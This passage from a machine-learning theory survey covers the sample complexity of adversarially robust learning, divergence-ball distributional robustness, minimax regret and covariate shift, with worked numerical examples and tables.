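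Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this idea into a short proof. Their learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the data and takes the majority vote. They take $n+1$ examples that some rule in the class fits robustly, and leave out one at a time. Suppose that for $q$ choices of the left-out example $i$, the vote trained on the other $n$ examples is wrong at some attacked version $z_i$ of example $i$. Then at least half of the rules trained without example $i$ are wrong at $z_i$. Every rule trained with example $i$ is correct at $z_i$, so any rule that is wrong there must come from a subset without example $i$.

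A counting argument shows that at least one sixteenth of all subsets lead to rules with $q/5$ or more of these errors. Any particular pattern of that many errors can come from at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets, since all the examples concerned must be missing. For $q\ge v$, the class can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ patterns. Hence

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\Big(\frac{eq}{v}\Big)^v,$$

which is impossible for $q>60v$. The expected robust error after $n$ examples is thus at most $60v/(n+1)$. With $v=1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.6%.

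The remaining difficulty is computational. A vote over all subsets needs $2^n$ runs of robust ERM. Montasser's version needs only on the order of $v^*$ runs on random samples, compared with about $n^v$ for the boosting method. Montasser also proves a lower bound for learners that access the class only through robust ERM. For every $v$ there are classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which any such learner that runs robust ERM fewer than $v^*$ times has a robust error above $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$, however much data it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three ERM rules is enough for the optimal rate.

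### A learner for each particular attack

The bound $v/\tau$ holds for the worst attack, so a learner facing a particular attack may need far fewer examples. Suppose a linear classifier uses infinitely many features and the adversary can arbitrarily change every feature after the first $d$. The VC dimension is infinite, but a learner that ignores the corruptible features needs only on the order of $d$ examples for a fixed accuracy.

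Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, constructed a learner that adapts to any combination of class and attack. It uses a graph whose vertices are all the data sets of size $n$ that some rule in the class fits robustly. An edge joins two data sets if they differ in a single example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and the adversary could turn both inputs into the same point $z$. A learner that has seen the other $n-1$ examples and receives $z$ must choose between the two labels, so directing an edge amounts to making a prediction. The learner chooses the directions that minimise the largest number of mistakes in any data set.

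When some rule in the class is perfectly robust, this learner's worst-case expected error with $2n-1$ examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with $n$. The method is impractical because the graph can be infinite, but it yields a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is learnable under the given attack. The 2022 paper conjectured that this dimension is at most of order $v$, and Montasser proved this in 2026.

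The paper also shows a limit of adversarial training, which uses the attack sets of the training inputs but not those of other inputs. The example uses pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, with a midpoint that the adversary can reach from only one of them. The class fixes the labels of the inputs and allows any labels at the midpoints. A learner that knows all the attack sets can label every midpoint correctly without any data. A learner that knows only the attack sets of its training inputs must guess at the other midpoints, and for every sample size there is an attack under which its expected robust error is at least $1/6$. This class has infinite VC dimension. For finite $v$, bagging attains the best rate in the worst case over attacks, even though it too uses only the attack sets of the training inputs.

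### Unknown perturbation sets

All these learners have at least a description of how the adversary can alter the training inputs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, replace this description with an attack oracle. The learner submits a predictor and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns an altered input that the predictor gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

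Learning is then possible for every attack exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension $L$. $L$ is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when inputs arrive one at a time, the learner predicts each label before seeing it, and some rule in the class is always right. For alarm thresholds on 1,023 possible voltages, $L=10$, because each mistake can halve the remaining range of thresholds. If the voltage can be any real number, the halving can continue forever, so $L$ is infinite even though $v=1$.

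A simple method runs an online learner on the training examples and feeds back every successful attack as a mistake. After at most $L$ mistakes, no attack on the training set succeeds. If some rule is perfectly robust, the method needs on the order of $L$ examples and $L^2$ queries for a fixed accuracy. A second method needs a number of examples that depends only on $v$ and $v^*$, but its original query bound was $L$ times an exponential function of $v$ and $v^*$. Montasser used bagging to reduce that function to a polynomial. Some classes require at least on the order of $L$ queries.

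Unlike a perfect oracle, a real attack program sometimes misses an altered input that would succeed. The 2021 paper therefore also gives a method that uses on the order of $L$ examples and queries to guarantee low error against future attacks by the same program. The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not adapt to the learner.

### Tolerance

Another way to make learning easier is to weaken the benchmark. A tolerant learner faces attacks of radius $r$, but its error only has to come close to that of the best rule under attacks of a slightly larger radius:

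$$R_r(\hat f)\le\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_{(1+\gamma)r}(f)+\tau.$$

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, extend this idea to attack sets of any shape by enlarging each set by a distance $s$ in all directions. For balls, $s=\gamma r$. They prove that a tolerant form of robust ERM succeeds if the class is regular, which means roughly that every point lies in some ball on which the rule predicts a single label. This excludes isolated weak points. With probability $1-\delta$, the method comes within $\tau$ of the benchmark after

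$$O\Big(\frac{v\,d}{\tau^2}\log\frac{d\,D}{\tau\,s\,\delta}\Big)$$

examples, where $D$ is the largest diameter of an attack set. Take linear classifiers with $d=10$ and $v=11$, and let $D=1$, $\tau=0.1$, $s=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. Making the tolerance ten times smaller increases the bound by only 19%, whereas doubling the dimension roughly quadruples it.

The factor $d\log(1/s)$ is what we would expect from replacing each attack set with a grid. If the adversary can choose among at most $k$ points for each input, the VC argument still works with $v\log k$ in place of $v$. A grid fine enough to put a point in every ball of width $s$ has on the order of $(D/s)^d$ points, so $\log k$ is about $d\log(D/s)$. In the counterexample, each ball contains so many weak points that $\log k$ is proportional to $n$, so this bound never guarantees success.

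The sample size grows slowly as $s$ shrinks, but the computation may grow quickly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, for some classes, a learner that can explore the attack sets only by drawing random points needs on the order of $(D/s)^d$ draws.

Without regularity, proper learning can fail even with tolerance. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, construct a class with $v=1$ on which every proper learner fails in this way, with Euclidean balls as the attack sets. They also show that a slightly improper learner succeeds. It runs robust ERM once at the larger radius, then labels each test input by the majority label that the fitted rule gives to the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around it. In the counterexample above, this smoothing removes all the isolated weak points, so every rule becomes the constant prediction $+$.

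If the smoothed rule errs at an attacked input, the fitted rule must err on about half of a small ball around that input. The small ball occupies a fraction $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^d$ of the larger attack ball, so a finite set of test points can detect the error. The following table compares the methods when some rule in the class is perfectly robust, which in the tolerant case means robust at the larger radius. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

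| Method | Tolerance | Examples | Runs of robust ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust ERM | none | no bound from $v$ alone | 1 |
| boosted vote, 2019 | none | $v\,v^*/\tau$ | $n^v$ |
| bagged vote, 2026 | none | $v/\tau$ | $v^*$ |
| robust ERM with smoothing, 2025 | $\gamma$ | $v\,d\log(1+1/\gamma)/\tau$ | 1 |

Since 2026, a learner no longer needs tolerance to avoid an exponential sample size. The remaining advantage of tolerance is that a single run of robust ERM is enough. However, the guarantee can be vacuous when the benchmark is much higher at radius $(1+\gamma)r$ than at $r$. For example, let a positive input at $1$ and a negative one at $-1$ be equally common, with $r=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.1$. A threshold at 0 withstands every attack of radius 0.95. At radius 1.045, the two attack sets overlap and every rule has a robust error of at least one half, so a tolerant learner may do no better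 than guessing.

### Linear separators and other natural classes

The weak points in the counterexample are artificial, and robust ERM works for linear classifiers under norm-limited attacks. But robust ERM can still fail on a natural class if the attack can be arbitrary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions whose boundary passes within a distance $W$ of the origin. Every such boundary cuts a sphere of radius slightly more than $W$ around the origin, so every classifier predicts $+$ somewhere on the sphere. The proof divides the sphere into patches, one for each set $T$ of $n$ out of $3n$ inputs, and gives all the inputs the label $-$. The attack on an input can reach every patch whose set contains that input. A classifier that predicts $+$ anywhere in the patch for $T$ is therefore vulnerable at all $n$ inputs in $T$, and for each $T$ some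 classifier is vulnerable only at those inputs. The rest of the argument is as before, with the same constants $1/8$ and $1/7$.

This construction depends on the limit $W$, because a boundary further from the origin could leave the whole sphere on the negative side. It also uses attack sets made of scattered patches, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They suggest that robust ERM may still succeed when the hypothesis class and the attack jointly satisfy certain conditions, but such conditions are hard to identify.

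Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition on the class alone that makes proper learning possible under every attack. The projection number $p$ is the smallest integer, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of rules from the class, some rule in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction $1/p$ of them disagree with it. If $p$ is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of $(p\,v\log p)/\tau$ examples when some rule is perfectly robust. This learner replaces the vote with a rule from the class that agrees with every clear majority. In the counterexample, $p$ is infinite because a large collection of different rules can predict $+$ almost unanimously at every point, but no rule in the class predicts $+$ everywhere. $p$ is also infinite for the bounded linear classifiers, because many of them can each cut off a different small patch of the sphere.

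The 2019 paper left open whether any specific neural network architecture has such a gap between proper and improper learning. Schmidt and colleagues found a large difference between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which either a failure of robust ERM or too few examples could explain. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among networks adversarially trained on random halves of the data would reduce that difference.

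## Test distributions that reweight the training distribution

Robust ERM fails on classes with isolated weak points because the adversary can move inputs to places where no training example lies. An adversary who can only make some examples more common and others rarer cannot do this. Under this kind of shift, ordinary ERM is nearly optimal for classification, but it may need far more data than it would without the shift.

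### Divergence balls

Let $P$ be the training distribution of whole examples $(x,y)$ and $Q$ a possible test distribution. The density ratio $L=dQ/dP$ is the factor by which an example becomes more common. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the $f$-divergence is

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_P[f(L)],$$

and the ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most $\rho$. The Cressie–Read family uses the functions

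$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1.$$

At $k=2$ the divergence is half the variance of the density ratio, a form of the $\chi^2$ divergence. As $k$ approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A smaller $k$ penalises very large density ratios less, so an adversary can inflate the probability of rare events more. For the furnace whose night readings rise from 10% to 50% of the data, the divergence is 0.89 at $k=2$, 0.65 at $k=1.5$ and 0.51 for KL.

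These balls model shifts in which some groups become more common, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention speech recognisers that work badly for people with minority accents. In the simplest case, the density ratio may not exceed $1/\alpha$, and the worst-case risk is the average loss of the worst group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. Suppose 90% of readings scatter around 0 and 10% around 1, with the same normal noise. Ordinary least squares estimates a mean of 0.1. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the robust estimate approaches 0.5, the value a learner who knew the two groups would choose to minimise the larger of the two groups' errors.

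However large $\rho$ is, no distribution in the ball includes inputs that never occur in training, but the adversary can make one label more likely relative to another at the same input.

### Worst-case error as a function of ordinary error

Let $A$ be the set of examples a classifier gets wrong, so that its ordinary error is $p = P(A)$. The adversary chooses $Q$ to make $Q(A)$ as large as possible. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives a short proof that this maximum depends only on $p$.

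Take any $Q$ in the ball and replace its density ratio by two constants, namely its average over $A$ and its average over all other examples. This leaves $Q(A)$ unchanged. Because $f$ is convex, Jensen's inequality ensures that the divergence does not increase. The adversary therefore loses nothing by treating all errors alike and all correct predictions alike. If the errors are to have probability $q$, the density ratio must be $q/p$ on $A$ and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ elsewhere, so the worst-case error is the largest $q\le1$ with

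$$p\,f\Big(\frac qp\Big)+(1-p)\,f\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big)\le\rho.$$

At $k=2$ the left side simplifies to $(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$. Solving for $q$ gives the worst-case error

$$\min\Big(1,\ p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\Big),$$

which reaches 1 at $p=1/(1+2\rho)$. For other values of $k$ the equation has to be solved numerically. The following table uses $\rho=0.5$.

| Ordinary error | Worst case, $k=2$ | Worst case, $k=1.5$ | Worst case, KL |
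|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 49.5% |

The calculation applies to any event, so the table also shows how much a group's share can grow. At $k=2$, a group that makes up 1% of the training distribution can make up 10.9% of the test distribution.

Small errors grow by the largest factor. At $k=2$, an error of 10% grows by a factor of four, and an error of 0.01% by a factor of about a hundred. In general, a small error $p$ grows to approximately $(k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\,p^{1-1/k}$.

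### Why ERM already minimises the robust training error

The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until the worst-case error reaches 1. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 1. The same holds on the training set, where the adversary reweights the $n$ examples, so a classifier that minimises the ordinary training error also minimises the robust training error. Likewise, choosing a tuning parameter by its worst-case validation error has no advantage over choosing it by its ordinary validation error.

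Robust ERM and ordinary ERM can choose different classifiers only when the budget is so large that even the best classifier has a worst-case training error of 1. All the classifiers then tie under robust ERM, while ordinary ERM still picks the most accurate one.

### How much more data the learner needs

Both methods can return the same classifier, but the learner still needs more data because a low worst-case error requires a much lower ordinary error. Suppose a classifier fails on a group that makes up 0.01% of the population. A sample of 1,000 examples contains no member of this group about 90% of the time. The failure hardly matters without a shift, but it produces a worst-case error of 1% when $k=2$ and $\rho=0.5$.

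If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ERM has an ordinary error of order $v/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. By the formula for small errors, its worst-case error is then of order

$$\frac vn+\rho^{1/k}\Big(\frac vn\Big)^{1-1/k}.$$

The first part is the statistical term and the second is the perturbation term. They are equal at the critical budget $\rho=v/n$, which is only 0.0011 for a linear classifier with ten inputs ($v=11$) trained on 10,000 examples. Unlike the perturbation term for smooth functions under attack, this one vanishes as $n$ grows. A perfect classifier stays perfect under any reweighting, so the robust benchmark is zero, and more data bring the learner closer to that benchmark.

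Aigner-Horev and colleagues express the result as a sample size. Let $\delta$ be the allowed failure probability and $k_*=k/(k-1)$. If a perfect classifier exists, reaching a worst-case error of $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ takes on the order of

$$\max\Big\{\frac1\tau,\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\tau^{k_*}}\Big\}\Big(v+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

examples. If no perfect classifier need exist, the learner has to come within $\tau$ of the lowest worst-case error in the class. This takes, up to logarithmic factors,

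$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\tau^2},\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\tau^{\max(k_*,2)}}\Big\}\Big(v+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

examples. The constants depend on $k$. The lower bounds hold for small $\tau$ and $\delta$ and cover every learner, including those that return a predictor outside the class.

For $\tau=0.01$ and $\rho=0.5$, the factors in front of $v+\log(1/\delta)$ are as follows.

| | No shift | $k=2$ | $k=1.5$ |
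|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect classifier exists | 100 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| None need exist | 10,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

With $v=11$ and $\delta=0.05$, each entry must be multiplied by 14. If a perfect classifier exists, the learner needs about 1,400 examples without a shift, 70,000 at $k=2$ and 3.5 million at $k=1.5$, ignoring constants. By the exact equation for $q$, a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of 0.0098% at $k=2$ and 0.00066% at $k=1.5$. These are about 100 and 1,500 times smaller than 1%, compared with factors of 50 and 2,500 from the first row of the table.

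In the second row, the shift costs nothing in order at $k=2$. To see why, consider a classifier with ordinary error $p$. Its training error typically misses $p$ by about $\sqrt{pv/n}$, and the map from ordinary to worst-case error has a slope of order $1+(\rho/p)^{1/k}$. The part of the resulting error that depends on $\rho$ is

$$\rho^{1/k}\sqrt{\frac vn}\;p^{\frac12-\frac1k}.$$

For $k<2$ the exponent of $p$ is negative, so the worst case is a classifier with a tiny error, of order $v/n$. This gives $\rho^{1/k}(v/n)^{1-1/k}$, which falls more slowly than $\sqrt{v/n}$. For $k>2$ the worst case is a classifier with a substantial error, where the map is no longer steep, and the learner's rate worsens only by a constant factor that depends on $\rho$. At $k=2$ all error levels contribute equally. When there may be no perfect classifier, the critical budget is therefore $\tau^{2-k}$ for $k<2$,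 or 0.1 in the example with $k=1.5$, and of order 1 for $k\ge2$.

ERM attains both sample sizes up to logarithmic factors. If a perfect classifier exists, a vote among several classifiers removes the logarithmic factor, but for some classes no proper learner can remove it. This limitation is small compared with the one under attacks on the inputs, where proper learners can fail at every sample size.

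Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Sample Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning under chi-square divergence*, had already proved that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable at $k=2$. For a fixed $\rho$, their upper bounds grew like $v/\tau^2$ with a perfect classifier and $v/\tau^4$ without one, and their lower bounds like $v/\tau$ and $v/\tau^2$. At $\tau=0.01$ this left gaps of a factor of 100 and 10,000. The correct exponent turned out to be 2 in both cases, which matches the upper bound in the first and the lower bound in the second. The exponent 4 comes from treating the map as if it were as steep everywhere as it is near zero. This turns a sampling error of $\sqrt{v/n}$ into a robust error of $(v/n)^{1/4}$, but sampling errors that large occur only where the map is much flatter.

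The case of the KL ball remains open. A KL ball of radius $\rho$ raises a small ordinary error $p$ to a worst-case error of about $\rho/\log(1/p)$, which falls extremely slowly as $p$ shrinks. With $\rho=0.5$, a worst-case error of 1% would require an ordinary error below $10^{-24}$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suspect that the required sample size no longer grows like a power of $1/\tau$.

### Losses other than the error rate

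For general losses the worst-case risk depends on the whole distribution of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong use the formula

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count, and the power $k_*$ gives the largest ones the most influence. This power is 3 at $k=1.5$ and 6 at $k=1.2$. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, this expression is too, which makes the robust problem practical to solve.

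They prove that for bounded losses the excess over the robust benchmark has the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$, but $n^{-1/3}$ at $k=1.5$ and $n^{-1/6}$ at $k=1.2$. Halving the excess takes 4, 8 and 64 times the data respectively.

The slower rates come from a two-point argument, which compares a distribution where the loss is always 0 with one where it equals 1 with probability $1/n$. A sample of $n$ examples from the second distribution contains only zero losses about 37% of the time, so no learner can reliably tell the two apart. Yet their worst-case risks differ by order $\rho^{1/k}n^{-1/k_*}$. With 10,000 examples and $\rho=0.5$, the difference is 1% at $k=2$, about the size of ordinary sampling error, and 2.6% at $k=1.5$. Duchi and Namkoong extend this argument from estimating the worst-case risk to choosing a predictor,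 using a loss that is linear in the parameter.

In this argument, the rare loss becomes rarer as the sample grows. If the distribution is instead fixed and smoothness conditions hold, the parameters of the robust predictor converge at the usual rate $1/\sqrt n$ and are approximately normal. A learner may therefore do much better than the minimax rate on a given problem.

The upper bound requires a finite set of predictors whose losses approximate all the others at every input, and some classes of finite VC dimension have no such set. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that even classifiers that label an interval of the real line positive have none, since two different intervals always disagree somewhere and their losses differ by 1 there. Their alternative bound, which depends on how well the class can fit random signs, covers such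 cases, but its rate is $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$, or $n^{-1/4}$ at $k=2$. For the error rate of a classifier, the direct calculation by Aigner-Horev and colleagues improves this to $n^{-1/2}$ and recovers the ordinary rate as $\rho$ tends to zero, whereas both general bounds grow without limit.

### Reweighting known groups

In practice, training replaces the error rate with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, and for that loss ordinary and robust ERM give different results. Hu and colleagues doubt that the difference helps. For a model with a single numerical output, they prove that a solution of robust ERM also solves, at least locally, an ordinary ERM problem with a steeper loss, which gives outliers more influence. Robust ERM may then lower the worst-case logistic loss without lowering the worst-case error rate.

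Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. They propose that the user sort the training examples into groups, for instance by class, place or time of collection, and that the adversary may only change the sizes of the groups. At $k=2$ and for moderate $\rho$, the worst-case error becomes

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho}\times(\text{standard deviation of the error rates across groups}),$$

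where each group counts in proportion to its size. If every example forms its own group, its error rate is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the earlier formula returns.

When the adversary can reweight only whole groups, the worst-case error no longer depends on $p$ alone. Suppose there are two equally large groups and $\rho=0.5$. A classifier with errors of 1% and 3% on the two groups has an ordinary error of 2% and a worst-case error of 3%. A second classifier, with an error of 2.5% on both groups, has an ordinary and worst-case error of 2.5%. Ordinary ERM selects the first classifier and robust ERM the second. If the adversary could reweight single examples, the worst-case errors would be 16% and 18.1%, and both methods would select the first.

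Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight data sets, using linear models, the logistic loss or its multiclass version, and a KL ball of radius 0.5. The table gives test errors for two of them, one of census data and one of printed letters. In the worst case, the adversary can change the class proportions.

| Training method | Census, ordinary | Census, worst case | Letters, ordinary | Letters, worst case |
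|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| robust ERM, single examples | 15.4% | 30.4% | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| robust ERM, classes | 18.7% | 19.1% | 19.3% | 22.5% |

Compared with ERM, reweighting whole classes lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets but usually raised the ordinary error. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so it shows that the method works against the shift the user anticipated, but not how it performs if the user chooses the wrong groups.

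Reweighting single examples can help too. Duchi and Namkoong trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network, using 60,000 images of digits, most handwritten and the rest typewritten. They chose $k=2$ and $\rho=50$, which lets the adversary put all the weight on any 1% of the data. When 1% of the training images were typewritten, robust training reduced the error on typewritten digits from 6.0% to 5.2%, and on typewritten nines from 10.7% to 5.8%. When 10% were typewritten, it reduced the overall error on typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.6%. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points.

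This does not contradict Hu and colleagues' theorem about the error rate, because the training used a logistic loss. The outcomes probably differ because of which examples are hard. In the digit data, many of the hardest examples came from the minority group and had correct labels. If the hardest examples are mislabelled, the same procedure concentrates on the wrong labels. Duchi and Namkoong give no general rule for choosing $k$ and $\rho$. One of their heuristics sorts the training data by the response, divides them into five groups, and picks the values with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group.

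### Noisy groups and minimax regret

A group can have high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict, rather than because the predictor is bad for that group. In the earlier example of readings that scatter around 0 and 1, suppose the first group has noise variance 2 and the second 0.5. An estimate $a$ has squared-error risks $a^2+2$ and $(1-a)^2+0.5$. The larger of the two is smallest at $a=0$, so the second group has no influence on the estimate. The adversary puts all the weight on the first group, although most of that group's loss is noise that no estimate can remove.

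Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a different objective. The regret of a predictor under a test distribution $Q$ is its risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the class attains under the same $Q$. Their learner minimises the worst-case regret,

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{Q}\Big[R_Q(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}R_Q(g)\Big].$$

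This is an excess risk whose benchmark changes with the test distribution. In the example it gives $a=0.5$ whatever the noise levels are.

Agarwal and Zhang give the example of a forecast $a$ for an outcome that is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, where $\mu$ may be anything from 0.5 to 1. The expected squared error is $(a-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$. The noise $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest at $\mu=0.5$, and minimising the worst-case risk gives $a=0.5$. If the outcome is certain ($\mu=1$), this forecast has a regret of 1/4. Minimising the worst-case regret instead gives $a=0.75$, which keeps the regret at or below 1/16. However, this forecast is worse than 0.5 when $\mu$ is below 0.625.

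The guarantee requires every test distribution to have a density ratio of at most $B$ relative to the training distribution. For bounded losses that change smoothly with the prediction, the learner's regret under every test distribution exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case regret by at most order $B/\sqrt n$, ignoring factors for the complexity of the class and of the set of test distributions. With squared loss and a convex class, the learner's worst-case regret is of the same order as the smallest achievable worst-case regret plus $B/n$. For $B=5$ and $n=10{,}000$, $B/\sqrt n$ is 0.05 and $B/n$ is 0.0005.

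Minimising the worst-case risk does not benefit from squared loss in this way. Agarwal and Zhang construct a problem with two test distributions and $B=2$ in which the excess over the robust benchmark is of order $1/\sqrt n$ with a fixed positive probability. The learner must estimate the noise level of each distribution to decide which is worse, and these estimates fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt n$. Regret subtracts the loss of the best predictor on the same examples, which removes most of this fluctuation.

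The method has several limitations. The analysis assumes a finite list of test distributions, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the list's length. To compute regrets, the learner must first solve a weighted ERM problem for every distribution on the list. It then alternates between raising the weight of the distributions with high regret and refitting the predictor. This procedure takes on the order of $n^2$ rounds, each with one weighted ERM fit, to bring its error down to order $B/n$. The bound is also of little use if no single predictor has low regret on every distribution.

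Regret can also favour a choice that few people would defend. Suppose a class contains three predictors with the following risks.

| Predictor | Risk under the first distribution | Risk under the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The lowest attainable risks are 0 and 0.40, so the worst-case regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51. Minimising regret selects the second predictor, whose risk is 0.01 lower than the third's under the first distribution but 0.50 higher under the second. Minimising the worst-case risk selects the third, and Agarwal and Zhang accept that this is arguably the better choice. The problem is that regret under the first distribution is measured against the first predictor, which is useless under the second distribution.

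When one predictor is best under every test distribution, it minimises both the worst-case risk and the worst-case regret. This holds, for example, for squared loss if the class contains the true regression function and the shift changes only the inputs. The finite-sample guarantees still differ. Minimising worst-case regret keeps the risk under each distribution close to the minimum for that distribution, whereas the bound for minimising worst-case risk only ensures that it is not much above the minimum for the noisiest one. Agarwal and Zhang also rescale the regrets so that, with squared loss and a convex class, the sampling error under each distribution depends on its own largest density ratio. The most extreme distribution on the list then no longer increases the sampling error for one close to the training distribution.

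## Covariate shift with a bounded density ratio

A divergence ball around the training distribution lets the adversary reweight inputs and labels together. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose the furnace mostly ran cool while the engineer collected data but will mostly run hot from now on. High voltages become more common, but any given voltage still indicates the same temperature.

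Let $p$ be the density of the training inputs and $q$ that of the test inputs. The budget $B$ limits their ratio:

$$q(x)\le B\,p(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The test average of any nonnegative loss is then at most $B$ times its training average. With $B=10$, a classifier that errs on 0.1% of the training distribution errs on at most 1% of the test distribution. Some limit of this kind is necessary. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) points out that without any assumption linking the two input distributions, no estimator of a linear model is consistent.

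In most of what follows, the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true regression function $f$, averaged over test inputs. This is an excess over the ordinary benchmark, which is also the robust benchmark because $f$ remains the best predictor under any reweighting of the inputs.

### Kernel ridge regression

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, determine the minimax rate for functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Such a space has a norm that measures how rough a function is. For functions on $[0,1]$, one example is $\|f\|^2=f(0)^2+\int_0^1 f'(x)^2dx$. Kernel ridge regression adds this norm to the training loss as a penalty and minimises

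$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve that follows the data less closely. The solution is a weighted sum of $n$ fixed curves, one for each training input, so finding it only requires solving $n$ linear equations.

Take functions of one variable with norm at most 1 and smoothness $\beta$, which here means a square-integrable derivative of order $\beta$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the minimax squared error has the rate

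$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2B}{n}\Big)^{\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+1}},$$

and kernel ridge regression attains it up to a logarithmic factor. This is the ordinary rate with $n/B$ in place of $n$.

The upper bound balances error from the penalty against error from noise. Without noise, the true function would have zero training loss and a penalty of at most $\lambda$. The fitted function does at least as well on the sum, so its squared error is at most $\lambda$ on training inputs and at most $\lambda B$ on test inputs. Noise adds about $\sigma^2B/n$ for each of the roughly $(\lambda B)^{-1/(2\beta)}$ features that the penalty leaves free. The two errors are equal when $\lambda B$ is the rate above, so the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $B^{-1/(2\beta+1)}$. A larger shift requires a weaker penalty because smoothing that causes little error on average in training can cause large errors where training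 inputs are rare. For $\beta=1$, $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 examples, $\lambda$ falls from 0.0022 without a shift to 0.0010 at $B=10$. To set $\lambda$, the learner needs an upper bound on $B$ but no other information about the test distribution.

The lower bound comes from a case where only one in $B$ training examples carries information about the function at the test inputs. The learner then has about $n/B$ useful examples, so the ordinary lower bound for a sample of that size applies.

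The shift thus multiplies the statistical term instead of adding a separate term that stays when $n$ grows. At $\beta=1$ and $B=10$ the factor is $10^{2/3}\approx4.6$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this raises the error from 0.0022 to 0.010 with 10,000 examples, and from 0.0001 to 0.00046 with a million. An attack that moves each input of a Lipschitz function by 0.1 adds about 0.01 at either sample size. Under covariate shift, training examples still appear wherever test inputs can fall, so with enough of them the learner finds the function it needs. An adversary who moves a test input hides its original position, and no training set can restore that information. The critical budget, at which the shift doubles the error, is $B=2^{3/2}\approx2.8$ for $\beta=1$ at every $n$.

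### Three shifts with the same B

For a Lipschitz function of one variable, a local calculation shows how closely the effect of $B$ matches dividing the sample size by $B$. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) uses an estimator that adjusts its neighbourhood to the number of examples nearby. Its squared error at $x$ is of order $(n\,p(x))^{-2/3}$, which depends on the training density $p$ but not on the test density. The following table averages this error over the test inputs for three shifts with $B=10$ and 10,000 examples, again with unit noise and without constants.

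| Training inputs | Test inputs | Squared error | Sample size with the same error and no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform on $[0,1]$ | uniform on $[0,0.1]$ | 0.0022 | 10,000 |
| 5% in the lower half of $[0,1]$, 95% in the upper half | uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.0057 | 2,300 |
| 90% at one voltage that never occurs in use, 10% uniform on $[0,1]$ | uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.010 | 1,000 |

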